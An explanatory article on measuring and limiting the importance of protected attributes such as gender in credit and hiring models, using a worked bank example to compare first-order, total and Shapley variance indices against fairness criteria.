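# Limiting the relative importance of protected attributes such as gender and ethnicity in decision models

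## What does it mean to limit how much a decision depends on gender or ethnicity?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs or which applicants to interview. Such a decision model is a function that takes facts about a person and returns a score, a price or a yes-or-no answer. Law and common opinion often require that characteristics such as gender and ethnicity not affect the result, or affect it only within limits. One way to make this requirement checkable by a computer is to measure the share of the variation in the model's output that is attributable to the characteristic, called its relative importance, and to set a cap on that share, called an importance constraint.

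*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the two stages in which many decision models usually work. When a bank assesses an applicant, for example, a risk score estimates how likely an outcome is given what the bank knows about them, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Protected attributes under United States law include race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. The list is short because discrimination, in this sense, concerns categories that have been used to treat people systematically worse without justification. A bank that turns down people with large debts treats them differently, but debtors are not a protected group.

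### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its influence

A decision can depend on gender or ethnicity even when the model does not take them as inputs. A model without these inputs is called blind, and the idea that blindness is enough to make it fair is called "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal definition, under which an algorithm is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lender Upstart, describes leaving out protected attributes as the typical way for lenders to avoid treating groups differently. It also explains that this approach falls short because ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as the omitted attribute.

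A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, though researchers dispute the exact definition and stricter ones exist. Most data about people contains proxies. Names on a CV can reveal gender, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. So can colleges and extracurricular activities, which have reintroduced gender into hiring models, according to *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026).

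A model can predict gender from many features that are each only weakly correlated with it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States at the time of writing. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. The best possible guess at a person's group is right 52% of the time with one feature, 69% with a hundred and 94% with a thousand. So when a bank deletes the gender column from a large data set and refits the model, the new model can still use what Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a redundant encoding, which is a way to predict the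 protected attribute from the other features. The new model may be essentially the same function as the old one.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) measures the importance of each variable in a model trained on the Adult data, a standard collection of 48,842 personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a common method. Each variable's importance is measured twice, once including the influence it has through correlated variables and once excluding it. The two figures differed noticeably for sex, because much of its influence reaches the prediction through other inputs. The paper concludes that removing sex from the inputs is not enough to make the predictor fair.

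In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, whose underwriting algorithm had used one such input, the "Cohort Default Rate". This is the average rate at which borrowers from a particular school default on federal loans. Although the rate describes a school and does not include anyone's ethnicity, the Attorney General alleged that its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised, in a statement reproduced in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). Earnest agreed to stop using the variable.

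### A small example

Real data sets are too tangled to show exactly where the influence goes, so it helps to have a case small enough to work out by hand. Take a bank with 1,000 applicants about whom it knows two things. The variable A is gender, with the code +1 for men and −1 for women. The variable X is about part-time work: −1 for people who work part-time, +1 for everyone else. Half the applicants are men and half work part-time. The two codes match for 80% of people, which fixes the whole table:

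| | Not part-time (X = +1) | Part-time (X = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Men (A = +1) | 400 | 100 |
| Women (A = −1) | 100 | 400 |

The product AX equals +1 for the 80% who match and −1 for the other 20%, so its average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is also their correlation. The bank computes a credit score

f = aA + bX,

where a and b are weights that it chooses and a higher score is better for the applicant.

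Now suppose the bank ignores gender by setting a = 0 and b = 1, so that the score is X. Men score 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, and women score −0.6. This still leaves a gap of 1.2 between the groups, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the bank lends to everyone who scores +1, it approves 400 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women. Yet a man and a woman with the same working pattern always get the same score. Most of the disagreement about constraints of this kind is over whether to judge a score by the gap between groups or by whether it treats men and women with the same working pattern alike.

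For any weights, the average gap is 2a + 1.2b, where 2a is the effect of using gender directly and 1.2b is the effect that comes through working hours. The figure 1.2 depends on who applies as well as on the formula, so nobody can tell from the formula alone how strongly a score depends on gender. If the codes had matched for only half the applicants, the same blind score would have left no gap. If they had matched for 95%, the gap would have been 1.8.

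Leaving a protected attribute out of a model can create a disparity that including it would avoid. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them. Suppose the insurer also knows race, and the preference for red is a linear function X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. The insurer can then subtract αA from X and divide by β to recover U, which causes the accidents, so in this example the model that uses race is the fair one.

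### What the common fairness criteria require

If blindness is the wrong test, the literature offers several alternatives. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats fairness criteria as different senses in which a protected attribute might be irrelevant to a prediction. Four of these criteria matter here.

- **Demographic parity**: the output has the same distribution in every protected group.
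- **Mean parity**: the average output is the same in every protected group.
- **Equalised odds**: among people with the same true outcome, the output does not depend on the protected attribute, so that (for example) men and women who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, and so do men and women who would default.
- **Counterfactual fairness**: the output for a given person would have had the same distribution if that person had belonged to another group, with all the effects of that change carried through.

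For a yes-or-no decision, mean parity and demographic parity are the same, since the average is the approval rate. For scores, mean parity can hold even when demographic parity is far from met. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while half of another group scores 20 and the other half 80. Both groups average 50, but a bank with a threshold of 60 would reject everyone in the first group and lend to half of the second.

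The blind score in the example fails mean parity by 1.2, so it also fails demographic parity. Whether it meets equalised odds depends on who repays, which the example leaves out. If repayment lined up exactly with X, the blind score would be a perfect predictor, and a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, however far apart the groups are. Whether it meets counterfactual fairness depends on why gender and part-time work are correlated, which the example also leaves out. If gender affects who ends up in part-time work, then changing gender would change some people's hours and therefore their scores, so the blind score fails. If gender played no part in causing the correlation, the score passes.

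Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a bank accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, so long as the acceptance percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor of default whenever default rates differ between groups. Their alternative, equalised odds, treats the recorded outcome as the truth, but Kusner and colleagues point out that the record can be biased. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records there overstate crime, and a model with equal error rates against those records reproduces the distortion. Counterfactual fairness avoids this problem, but only if somebody can supply a causal model of how the protected attribute affects everything else. A bank cannot adopt all the criteria at once, because they generally conflict.

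### The proposal: name the inputs, choose an index, set a bound

The criteria as stated are all-or-nothing, but real models nearly always miss them by some amount, so in practice someone has to decide how large a miss to tolerate. Bénesse and colleagues therefore relax perfect fairness into an inequality, which requires some measure of dependence between the output and the protected attribute to stay below a small number ε. They show that importance indices from engineering can serve as this measure.

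*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) builds a specification language on this idea. In its simplest form, one names the sensitive inputs or sets of inputs, chooses an index of their importance to the decision, and sets an upper bound on that index. In Ruess's example of a bank, one could call a credit decision fair with respect to gender if gender has negligible relative importance in it.

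The first step allows sets of attributes because looking at single attributes can mislead. Ruess takes this point from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who analysed a discrimination suit by Black women. The court dismissed the suit because the employer had hired women, although those women were white. Bénesse and colleagues give an artificial example in which gender and ethnicity are independent, each takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the score is their product. Men and women then have the same average score, as do the two ethnic groups, but the two attributes together determine the score exactly. Depending on the index, this model could satisfy separate limits on gender and ethnicity, but it would violate a limit on the set {gender, ethnicity}.

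Most of the mathematics goes into choosing an index of how much an attribute matters. Ruess starts from the idea that a sensitive attribute matters a lot if the average score changes a lot from one group to another. When inputs are correlated, however, the same change can be attributed to several of them, so Ruess uses a rule to divide the credit. Ruess argues that this rule is the only way to measure fairness, but the argument depends heavily on accepting a few conditions for what counts as an equitable division.

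Where to set the bound is a social judgement. Ruess says that what counts as fair depends on what people find acceptable in a given context, and no theorem determines the number. In some settings there are good reasons to set it above zero. Sharma points out that credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet lenders may use them by general agreement. The length of a person's credit history helps to predict repayment but also indicates their age. Lenders commonly drop an input once they have flagged it as a proxy, which makes their predictions worse. A limit on importance lets them keep the input but restrict its influence.

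For this kind of check, the auditor needs to run the model and know how its inputs are distributed, but can treat the model itself as a black box. The auditor also needs data on the protected attribute. To find the gap of 1.2 in the example, the auditor had to know which applicants were women, even though the score did not use that fact. Lenders often lack such records and estimate group membership from surnames and addresses instead.

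The indices are older than the debate about fairness and come from three fields. Engineers who run slow computer simulations want to know which uncertain inputs drive the result, so they split the variance of the output into parts that belong to single inputs and parts that belong to combinations. The Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are the classic version. In game theory, Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide what a team earns among its members when each person's contribution depends on who else is already there. Statisticians faced the same problem in regression, where correlated predictors jointly explain an outcome and each one's share is unclear. In 2014, the statistician Art Owen proposed a way to connect these ideas, which treats the inputs of a model as the team and the variance they explain as the earnings.

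When the inputs to a linear model are independent, the engineering and regression measures give the same answer. Gender and part-time work are not independent, and the indices give different results for the blind score. Some attribute part of the score's variation to gender, because knowing an applicant's gender helps predict the score, while others attribute none to it, because the formula doesn't use gender.

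## How is the importance of an attribute measured?

Gender's share of the variation in the blind score is 36%, 18% or zero, depending on the index. All three figures are calculated from the same quantity, the variance that a set of inputs explains.

### Explained variance

Suppose someone has to guess an applicant's score and knows only some of the facts about them. The best guess, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is the mean score of all applicants who share those facts. If the facts matter to the score, the guess changes from one applicant to the next. If they don't, it is the same for everyone. The variance of the guess therefore measures how much the facts explain. For any set u of inputs,

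val(u) = Var(E[f | X_u]),

where X_u stands for the values of the inputs in u, and E[f | X_u] is the mean score given those values. If u is empty, val(u) is zero, and if u contains every input, val(u) is the whole variance of the score. For any set in between, the variance splits in two:

Var(f) = val(u) + E[Var(f | X_u)].

The last term is the variance that remains, on average, among people who share the facts in u.

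In the bank example, the blind score is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half, so its variance is 1. Someone who knows only an applicant's gender will guess the group average, 0.6 or −0.6, and the variance of that guess is 0.6² = 0.36. The remaining 0.64 is variation within each gender. Someone who knows whether the applicant works part-time knows the score exactly, so val for part-time work is 1.

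Gender is not an input to the blind score, but the auditor can list it as an input with a weight of zero and apply the definition as usual. Owen and Prieur (2016) point out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that relabelling the values of an input leaves its explanatory power unchanged, so gender can be coded as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1 without changing its measured importance.

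### The first-order and total indices

The first-order index of input i is

S_i = val({i}) / Var(f),

the share of the variation that one can explain by knowing this input and nothing else. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(f | X_−i)] / Var(f),

where X_−i stands for all the inputs except i. It is the share that one cannot explain when this input is the only one missing. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, describe it as a deletion loss, meaning the error that appears when someone removes the input and predicts the output from the rest. It is zero exactly when the other inputs are enough to work out the output. Both indices extend to sets such as {gender, ethnicity} if one puts the set in place of the single input.

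Auditors now also apply the first-order index to language models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports it for simulated university admissions. When the test inputs contained no protected attributes, grade point average had an index of 0.41 in Llama 3.1-8B's decisions and 0.63 in Ministral-8B's. The number of recommendation letters had indices of 0.07 and 0.05, respectively.

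The two indices come apart when inputs work in combination. Ruess uses a small example from earlier work by Huang and Marques-Silva, in which three independent inputs are each true or false with equal probability and the output is

Y = (X1 and X2) or (not X1 and X3).

The output equals X2 when X1 is true and X3 when X1 is false. For example, suppose a lender approves men who pass an income test (X2) and women who pass a savings test (X3), and half of each group would pass each test. Half the men and half the women then get loans, so gender (X1) alone does not help predict the decision, and its first-order index is zero. But half of all applicants pass exactly one of the tests, and gender determines the decision for them, so the total index of X1 is 1/2.

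Because the inputs are independent, one can take the variance of Y apart completely. The method goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who showed in 1948 that a function of independent inputs splits in only one way into uncorrelated pieces, one for each input and one for each combination of inputs. If z1, z2 and z3 are the three inputs coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, the split is

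Y = 1/2 + (z2 + z3 + z1z2 − z1z3)/4.

Each of the four terms contributes 1/16 to the variance of Y, which is 1/4. X2 and X3 each have a term of their own, while X1 appears only in the products. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from its own term, so it leaves out interactions. Its total index also includes every interaction the input takes part in, so the total indices together count each interaction once for every input involved. Cho and Joseph show that, when the inputs are independent, the first-order indices sum to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. In this example the sums are 1/2 and 3/2.

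### What changes when inputs are correlated

For the blind score, by contrast, the first-order indices sum to more than the total indices. The first-order indices are 0.36 for gender and 1 for part-time work, a sum of 1.36. The total index is 0 for gender, because part-time work already determines the score, and 0.64 for part-time work, the share of the variance that remains once gender is known. The total indices therefore sum to 0.64.

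This happens because part-time work can explain everything that gender explains. First-order indices count this shared 0.36 twice. Total indices include only what no other input can explain, so they leave it out. Cho and Joseph give an extreme case in which the output is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Both total indices are zero, even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

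Hoeffding's method does not solve the problem of correlated inputs. When Owen and Prieur apply it to a weighted sum of two correlated inputs, the resulting terms are themselves correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total variance. The decomposition is also no longer unique, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) concludes that one can no longer read a Sobol' index as a percentage of variance explained. Each index still has the predictive meaning given above.

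Some statisticians have built a substitute decomposition for use when inputs are correlated. Owen and Prieur find that it needs strong assumptions about how the inputs vary together, which fail even for correlated normal variables. They also find that it can give negative importance to an input the model uses, which would rank that input below one the model does not use.

Bénesse and colleagues distinguish between inputs that affect the output directly, jointly with another input (as the switch X1 does), or through a "bouncing" effect, in which an input affects the output only through another input. To separate these effects, they compute both the first-order and the total index twice, with and without the input's influence through its correlation with other inputs. Gender has only a bouncing effect on the blind score, so both of its indices that include correlation are positive and the other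 two are zero.

All of these indices rest on averages, so they can miss differences in spread. In the earlier example of two groups that both average 50 but differ in spread, group membership has a first-order index of zero. Bénesse and colleagues also use the Cramér–von Mises index, which depends on the whole distribution. To compute it, one finds the first-order index for whether a person scores at or below a given threshold, then takes a weighted average over all thresholds. In the example, this gives 1/3 if the two groups are equally large.

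### The Shapley effect

The Shapley effect is a rule for dividing the overlap. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in some order, and crediting each with the explained variance it adds at the moment of its reveal. An input that comes early gets credit for whatever it shares with the others, and one that comes late gets only what is left. The Shapley effect is the average credit over all possible orders, divided by the variance of the output. With d inputs,

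Sh_i = (1/Var(f)) × Σ_u [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] × [ val(u ∪ {i}) − val(u) ],

where the sum runs over all sets u that do not contain i, and |u| is the number of inputs in u. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in u come before i. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, which makes large models expensive to analyse.

For the blind score, gender and part-time work can be added in only two orders. If gender comes first, it explains 0.36 and part-time work adds 0.64. If part-time work comes first, it explains everything and gender adds nothing. Gender's Shapley effect is therefore (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18, and that of part-time work is (0.64 + 1)/2 = 0.82.

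| Index for the blind score | Gender | Part-time work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.36 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Total index | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shapley effect | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives general formulas for a model that uses only one of two normal inputs with correlation ρ. The unused input has a first-order index of ρ², a total index of 0 and a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. The same formulas hold for the bank's two-valued inputs, with ρ = 0.6.

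With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always the midpoint between the first-order and the total index. With more inputs, it still lies between the two indices if the inputs are independent, but it can fall outside that range if they are correlated. Iooss and Prieur study the output X1 + X2X3, where X1 and X3 are correlated. When all three inputs have variance 1 and the squared correlation is 1/2, the first-order and total indices of X3 are both 0.25, while its Shapley effect is about 0.29.

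The inputs in the Boolean example are independent, so the rule splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Before division by the variance of Y, X1's share is half of each product term, or 1/16 in total. X2 and X3 each get their own term plus half of one product term, or 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32. The three shares sum to 1/4, the variance of Y. Ruess's paper gives 1/32 for X1, but this is an arithmetic error, since the terms written out there add up to 1/16.

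The Shapley effects of the three inputs are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 of the variance. Ruess concludes that if all three inputs were sensitive, the decision would be least biased with respect to X1. This ranking depends on the choice of index, because the total index is 1/2 for all three inputs.

A related measure, the Shapley-Owen interaction index, is for inputs taken together. For a pair i and j one computes

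val(u ∪ {i, j}) − val(u ∪ {i}) − val(u ∪ {j}) + val(u)

for each set u of the other inputs, and averages the results with weights like those above. A positive value means that the pair explains more together than its members do separately, and a negative value usually means that they overlap. In the blind score there are no other inputs, so the index for gender and part-time work is 1 − 0.36 − 1 + 0 = −0.36.

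The Shapley effect divides shared credit, so it depends on how many inputs share it. Cho and Joseph report an example by Verdinelli and Wasserman in which p perfectly correlated inputs each receive 1/p, even if the formula uses only one of them. In the bank example, suppose the auditor's data contain the part-time variable twice, under two names. Gender then receives the 0.36 only if it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley effect drops from 0.18 to 0.12. With ten copies it would be about 0.03. The applicants' scores and gender's first-order index of 0.36 stay the same. Anyone who limits a Shapley effect therefore also has to fix the list of inputs.

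### What "the only fair attribution" means

Ruess's claim that Shapley-Owen effects are the only fair attribution rests on a theorem Shapley proved in 1953. For single inputs, the theorem starts from four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares of all the inputs add up to val of the complete set.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
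- Additivity: if val is the sum of two functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares under those two functions.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions for every possible val, and it is the average over orders described above.

Additivity has the least obvious connection with fairness. Ruess notes that a single axiom, balanced contributions, can replace the last three. It requires that adding j change i's share by as much as adding i changes j's. In the blind score, adding part-time work to the list lowers gender's share from 0.36 to 0.18, and adding gender lowers part-time work's share from 1 to 0.82, a drop of 0.18 in both cases.

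The theorem takes val as given, however, and the choice of val determines whether gender counts in the blind score. Under the definition used so far, gender is not a dummy, because gender alone explains 0.36. Another common method fills in the unknown inputs with random draws from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes this method as the conventional one for explaining predictions. It removes the correlation between gender and part-time work, so someone who knew only that an applicant was a woman would guess 0, the average over everybody, instead of −0.6. With explained variance measured this way, gender is a dummy and receives 0, and part-time work receives 1. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms alone can't establish that 18% is the right figure.

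Other researchers reject one or more of the axioms. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, object to efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the total. This makes sense when players divide money they have earned together, but in models of people's preferences there may be nothing to divide. Comfort, for instance, rises with temperature up to a point and then falls, so setting every attribute to its highest value does not give a meaningful total. The objection is weaker for variance, because variance is a total that can sensibly be divided.

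Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, start from a different axiom. An input should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. Shapley values violate this axiom. In a simulation with two inputs whose correlation was 0.6, as in the bank example, the outcome depended on only one input, but Shapley values also gave the other some importance. They regard this as a false discovery, but accept that people may reasonably disagree about correlated inputs in general. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area provide largely the same information, so someone interested in unique information would give both low importance, while someone who only wants to predict the price might not.

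Cho and Joseph build on the proportional marginal effects of Herin and colleagues, a rule that gives unused inputs zero importance. It still divides the whole variance among the inputs, but it gives some orders of the inputs more weight than others. In one of their examples, the output is X1 + X2 + 0.001X3, and X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1. The Shapley effect of X3 is 0.2028, and its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. For the blind score, the proportional rule gives gender 0 and part-time work 1. Only Shapley's rule meets all four axioms, and the proportional rule breaks additivity. *ESENSC* (2026) also derives a different attribution rule from a different set of axioms.

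Whether a measure should assign importance to an input the model does not use depends on the purpose. A scientist who wants to know what causes a disease has good reason to avoid this. For a regulator who worries about proxies, it may be the reason for measuring importance, because a rule that always gives unused inputs zero also gives gender zero in every model that does not use it.

### Attributing predictions, accuracy or the gap itself

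Shapley's formula works for any quantity defined for every set of inputs. SHAP, a widely used tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to one prediction at a time. For example, a man has a blind score of 1 because he does not work part-time. From his gender alone, we would expect 0.6. Gender adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it contributes the average, 0.3, and part-time work contributes 0.7. For a woman with the same working pattern and score, gender contributes −0.3 and part-time work 1.3. If we fill in unknown inputs while ignoring the correlation between gender and part-time work, gender contributes 0 and part-time work 1 for both people. This shortcut simplifies the computation, but Ruess warns that it can produce incorrect explanations and considers this unacceptable when the subject is fairness.

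Contributions to single predictions also cancel out when averaged. Gender adds 0.3 for every man and subtracts 0.3 for every woman, so its average contribution is zero. The variance-based effect avoids this because it uses squared differences.

A second option is to divide a model's accuracy among its inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed such a measure, SAGE, in 2020. It values a set of inputs by how much they reduce the model's prediction error. This requires data on true outcomes, such as who repaid, and it doesn't measure how well gender predicts the model's score. If repayment were unrelated to working hours, there would be no accuracy to divide between gender and part-time work, but gender would still predict the blind score as well as before.

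Begley and colleagues instead divide up the gap between the two groups' average predictions. They give each prediction a positive weight for people in one group and a negative weight for people in the other, scaled so that the average weighted prediction over everybody equals this gap. Shapley's formula then splits the gap among the inputs, with unknown inputs filled in from the whole population. For the bank's score f = aA + bX, this gives 2a to gender and 1.2b to part-time work, the same direct and indirect parts of the gap as before.

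One test of the method used the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. It compared an ordinary model with one retrained under a penalty on the influence of sex until the output no longer depended on that input. The contribution of sex to the gap fell to zero, but the contributions of marital status and relationship rose. The two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The second model would therefore have met a limit on the contribution of sex, even though the sum of the contributions was almost the same for both models. Because that sum equals the gap, moving influence from one input to another cannot reduce it.

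One can divide up a difference in error rates in the same way. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) trained a classifier on the same data with four inputs: age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. The true positive rate, here the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier correctly identifies, differed between men and women by about 24 percentage points. They express this gap as 0.482, in units of the 0.5 rate that random guessing would achieve. Age contributed 0.430 to it, hours 0.281, education 0.067 and marital status −0.296. Shares of a gap, unlike shares of variance, can be negative, and here marital status narrowed the gap.

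These figures don't establish what would happen if somebody intervened. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out that such decompositions ignore possible causal relations among the inputs. For instance, if age affects how many hours people work, part of the contribution attributed to hours might be due to age.

The figures also depend on the rule used to divide the gap among the inputs. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with other rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) but not the dummy axiom. One of them, the equal surplus value, assigns each input what it achieves alone and then divides the remainder equally. Under this rule, the contribution of age rises from 0.430 to 0.817. The contribution of education changes from 0.067 to −0.152, but neither value differs significantly from zero. The total gap is the same under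 both rules.

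## What does each kind of importance constraint require?

Suppose a regulator tells the bank that gender may account for at most 5% of the variation in its credit score. For f = aA + bX, the variance of the score is a² + 1.2ab + b², and the first-order index, total index and Shapley effect of gender are

S = (a + 0.6b)² / Var(f),  T = 0.64a² / Var(f),  Sh = (S + T)/2.

Multiplying a score by a constant changes none of these importance measures, so the bank can set b = 1 and look for a weight on gender, a, that complies. If the regulator meant the first-order index, a must lie between −0.78 and −0.42. If the regulator meant the total index, a must lie between −0.24 and 0.35. These ranges do not overlap, and the blind score (a = 0) falls only in the second. If the regulator meant the Shapley effect, no value of a complies.

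Disagreements this large can arise without a contrived example. Bénesse and colleagues simulated an output of 0.7 times a permitted input plus 0.3 times a protected attribute, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The protected attribute has a first-order index of 0.53 and a total index of 0.09, so the model would meet a 10% limit on the total index but far exceed the same limit on the first-order index.

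### What a limit of zero means

Setting the limit at zero makes it easiest to see what each index controls. The first-order index is zero when a + 0.6b, which is half the gap between the average scores of men and women, equals zero. In any model, the variance of the group averages is zero only if the averages are equal, so a zero first-order index is equivalent to mean parity.

Bénesse and colleagues match the first-order index with demographic parity (which they call statistical parity). An index of zero guarantees demographic parity for yes-or-no decisions, but for scores it guarantees only that the group averages are equal, not that the scores are independent of the group. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use the same variance of group averages but don't divide it by the variance of the output. They call the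 goal mean demographic parity, and prefer it because methods that push for full independence can make predictions less accurate even when the group averages are already equal.

The total index of gender is zero when a = 0, which is the blind score. Bénesse and colleagues match a zero total index with a ban on disparate treatment, under which the model may not treat two people differently if they differ only in the protected attribute. Their example is a university where men and women apply to different departments, some of which are harder to get into. Gender may affect admission through the choice of department, but not in any other way. A limit on the total index expresses this rule, while a limit on the first-order index would also count the effect of the departments against the university.

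In this part of their mapping, the formula and the label next to it refer to different indices, and the formula is the one to follow. It gives the variance that remains once the permitted inputs are known, so the blind score passes. The label names another of their four indices, which includes the attribute's influence through correlated inputs. With normally distributed inputs and a correlation of 0.6, a blind score would have a value of 0.36 on that index and fail. Their remark that the criterion captures every possible influence of the attribute is true only of the index named in the label.

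A zero total index also does not quite prove that the formula ignores gender. Suppose the bank's records include a form of address, Mr or Ms, that always agrees with the gender column A, and the score is simply A. Each column makes the other unnecessary, so both have a total index of zero, even though the score depends only on gender. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between an attribute that the function never responds to and one that adds no information once the others are known. They prove that the two coincide under several conditions, one of which is that the other inputs do not determine the attribute. An auditor can avoid this problem by limiting the total index of the set {gender, form of address}, which is 1 in this case. Cho and Joseph explain that the total index of a set is zero exactly when one can delete the whole set and still predict the output as well as before.

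Full demographic parity requires an index that depends on the whole distribution of the output. Raskutti and colleagues express parity as zero mutual information between the attribute and the output. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only if they are independent. The Cramér–von Mises index also works, because it is zero only if the share of people at or below any score is the same in every group.

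*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proposes a constraint between mean parity and demographic parity, which equalises the groups only at chosen quantiles or cutoffs. It argues that full demographic parity can require heavy distortions of the predictions in ranges where nobody has a fairness concern. For a lender with a single cutoff, the proposal means limiting the first-order index of the yes-or-no decision at that cutoff.

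Applying the indices to something other than the output gives other criteria. Bénesse and colleagues point out that when the first-order index of the model's error is zero, the average error is the same in every group. For equalised odds, they measure how far the group averages differ among people with the same true outcome. A value of zero again guarantees the criterion for yes-or-no decisions, but for scores it equalises only the averages. Raskutti and colleagues use mutual information among people with the same outcome, which covers the whole distribution.

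Counterfactual fairness fits less well, because it concerns what would happen if the attribute changed. Raskutti and colleagues show that zero statistical dependence is equivalent to zero causal effect when the attribute is randomly assigned. Gender is not randomly assigned, but Bénesse and colleagues note that researchers usually assume none of the other variables cause protected attributes, which makes correlations easier to interpret causally. But Raskutti and colleagues compare the distribution of outputs across whole populations, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition applies to each person. A model can therefore pass the population test even if changing the attribute would change every person's score, as long as those changes balance out.

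### What a limit on the Shapley effect requires

The Shapley effect of input i is a weighted average of the differences val(u ∪ {i}) − val(u), where u runs over all sets of other inputs. The weights are all positive, and no difference is negative because knowing another input never makes the best guess worse, so the average is zero only if every difference is zero. The difference is the numerator of the first-order index when u is empty, and of the total index when u contains all the other inputs. A model with a zero Shapley effect for gender must therefore satisfy mean parity, and its output must not depend on gender once the other inputs are known.

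*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) uses the same argument to show that one can safely fix an input at a constant value if its Shapley effect is zero. Iooss and Prieur add that a Shapley effect close to zero means the input makes no significant contribution through interactions or correlation. Neither Sobol' index can show this directly when inputs are correlated.

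The bank can have both a zero total index and mean parity only if it gives everyone the same score. A zero total index requires a = 0, and mean parity requires a + 0.6b = 0, so b must also be zero. A more flexible formula doesn't help. Any score that ignores gender has one value for people who work part-time and one for everybody else. Since 80% of women and 20% of men work part-time, the average scores of women and men are equal only if the two values are equal.

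A limit has to be well above zero to leave room for a useful score. As a moves from 0 towards −0.6, the first-order index falls and the total index rises. Their midpoint, the Shapley effect, is lowest at a = −1/3, where both indices are 0.10. No non-constant score that the bank can compute from gender and part-time work has a smaller Shapley effect. For a linear score with one proxy whose correlation with the attribute is ρ, the minimum Shapley effect is (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2, which is about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.28 for a correlation of 0.9. A 5% Shapley limit would therefore allow a useful score when the correlation is 0.3 but not when it is 0.9.

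The table compares four scores. All the indices are for gender.

| Score | Average gap | First-order | Total | Shapley | Cramér–von Mises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (blind) | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| X − A/3 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| X − 0.6A (gap-removing) | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| AX | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gap-removing score has a = −0.6 and b = 1. Among people who don't work part-time, women score 1.6 and men 0.4. Among part-time workers, women score −0.4 and men −1.6. Both genders average zero, but a woman scores 1.2 points more than a man with the same working pattern. The blind score has a gap of 1.2 between the gender averages but none between women and men with the same working pattern.

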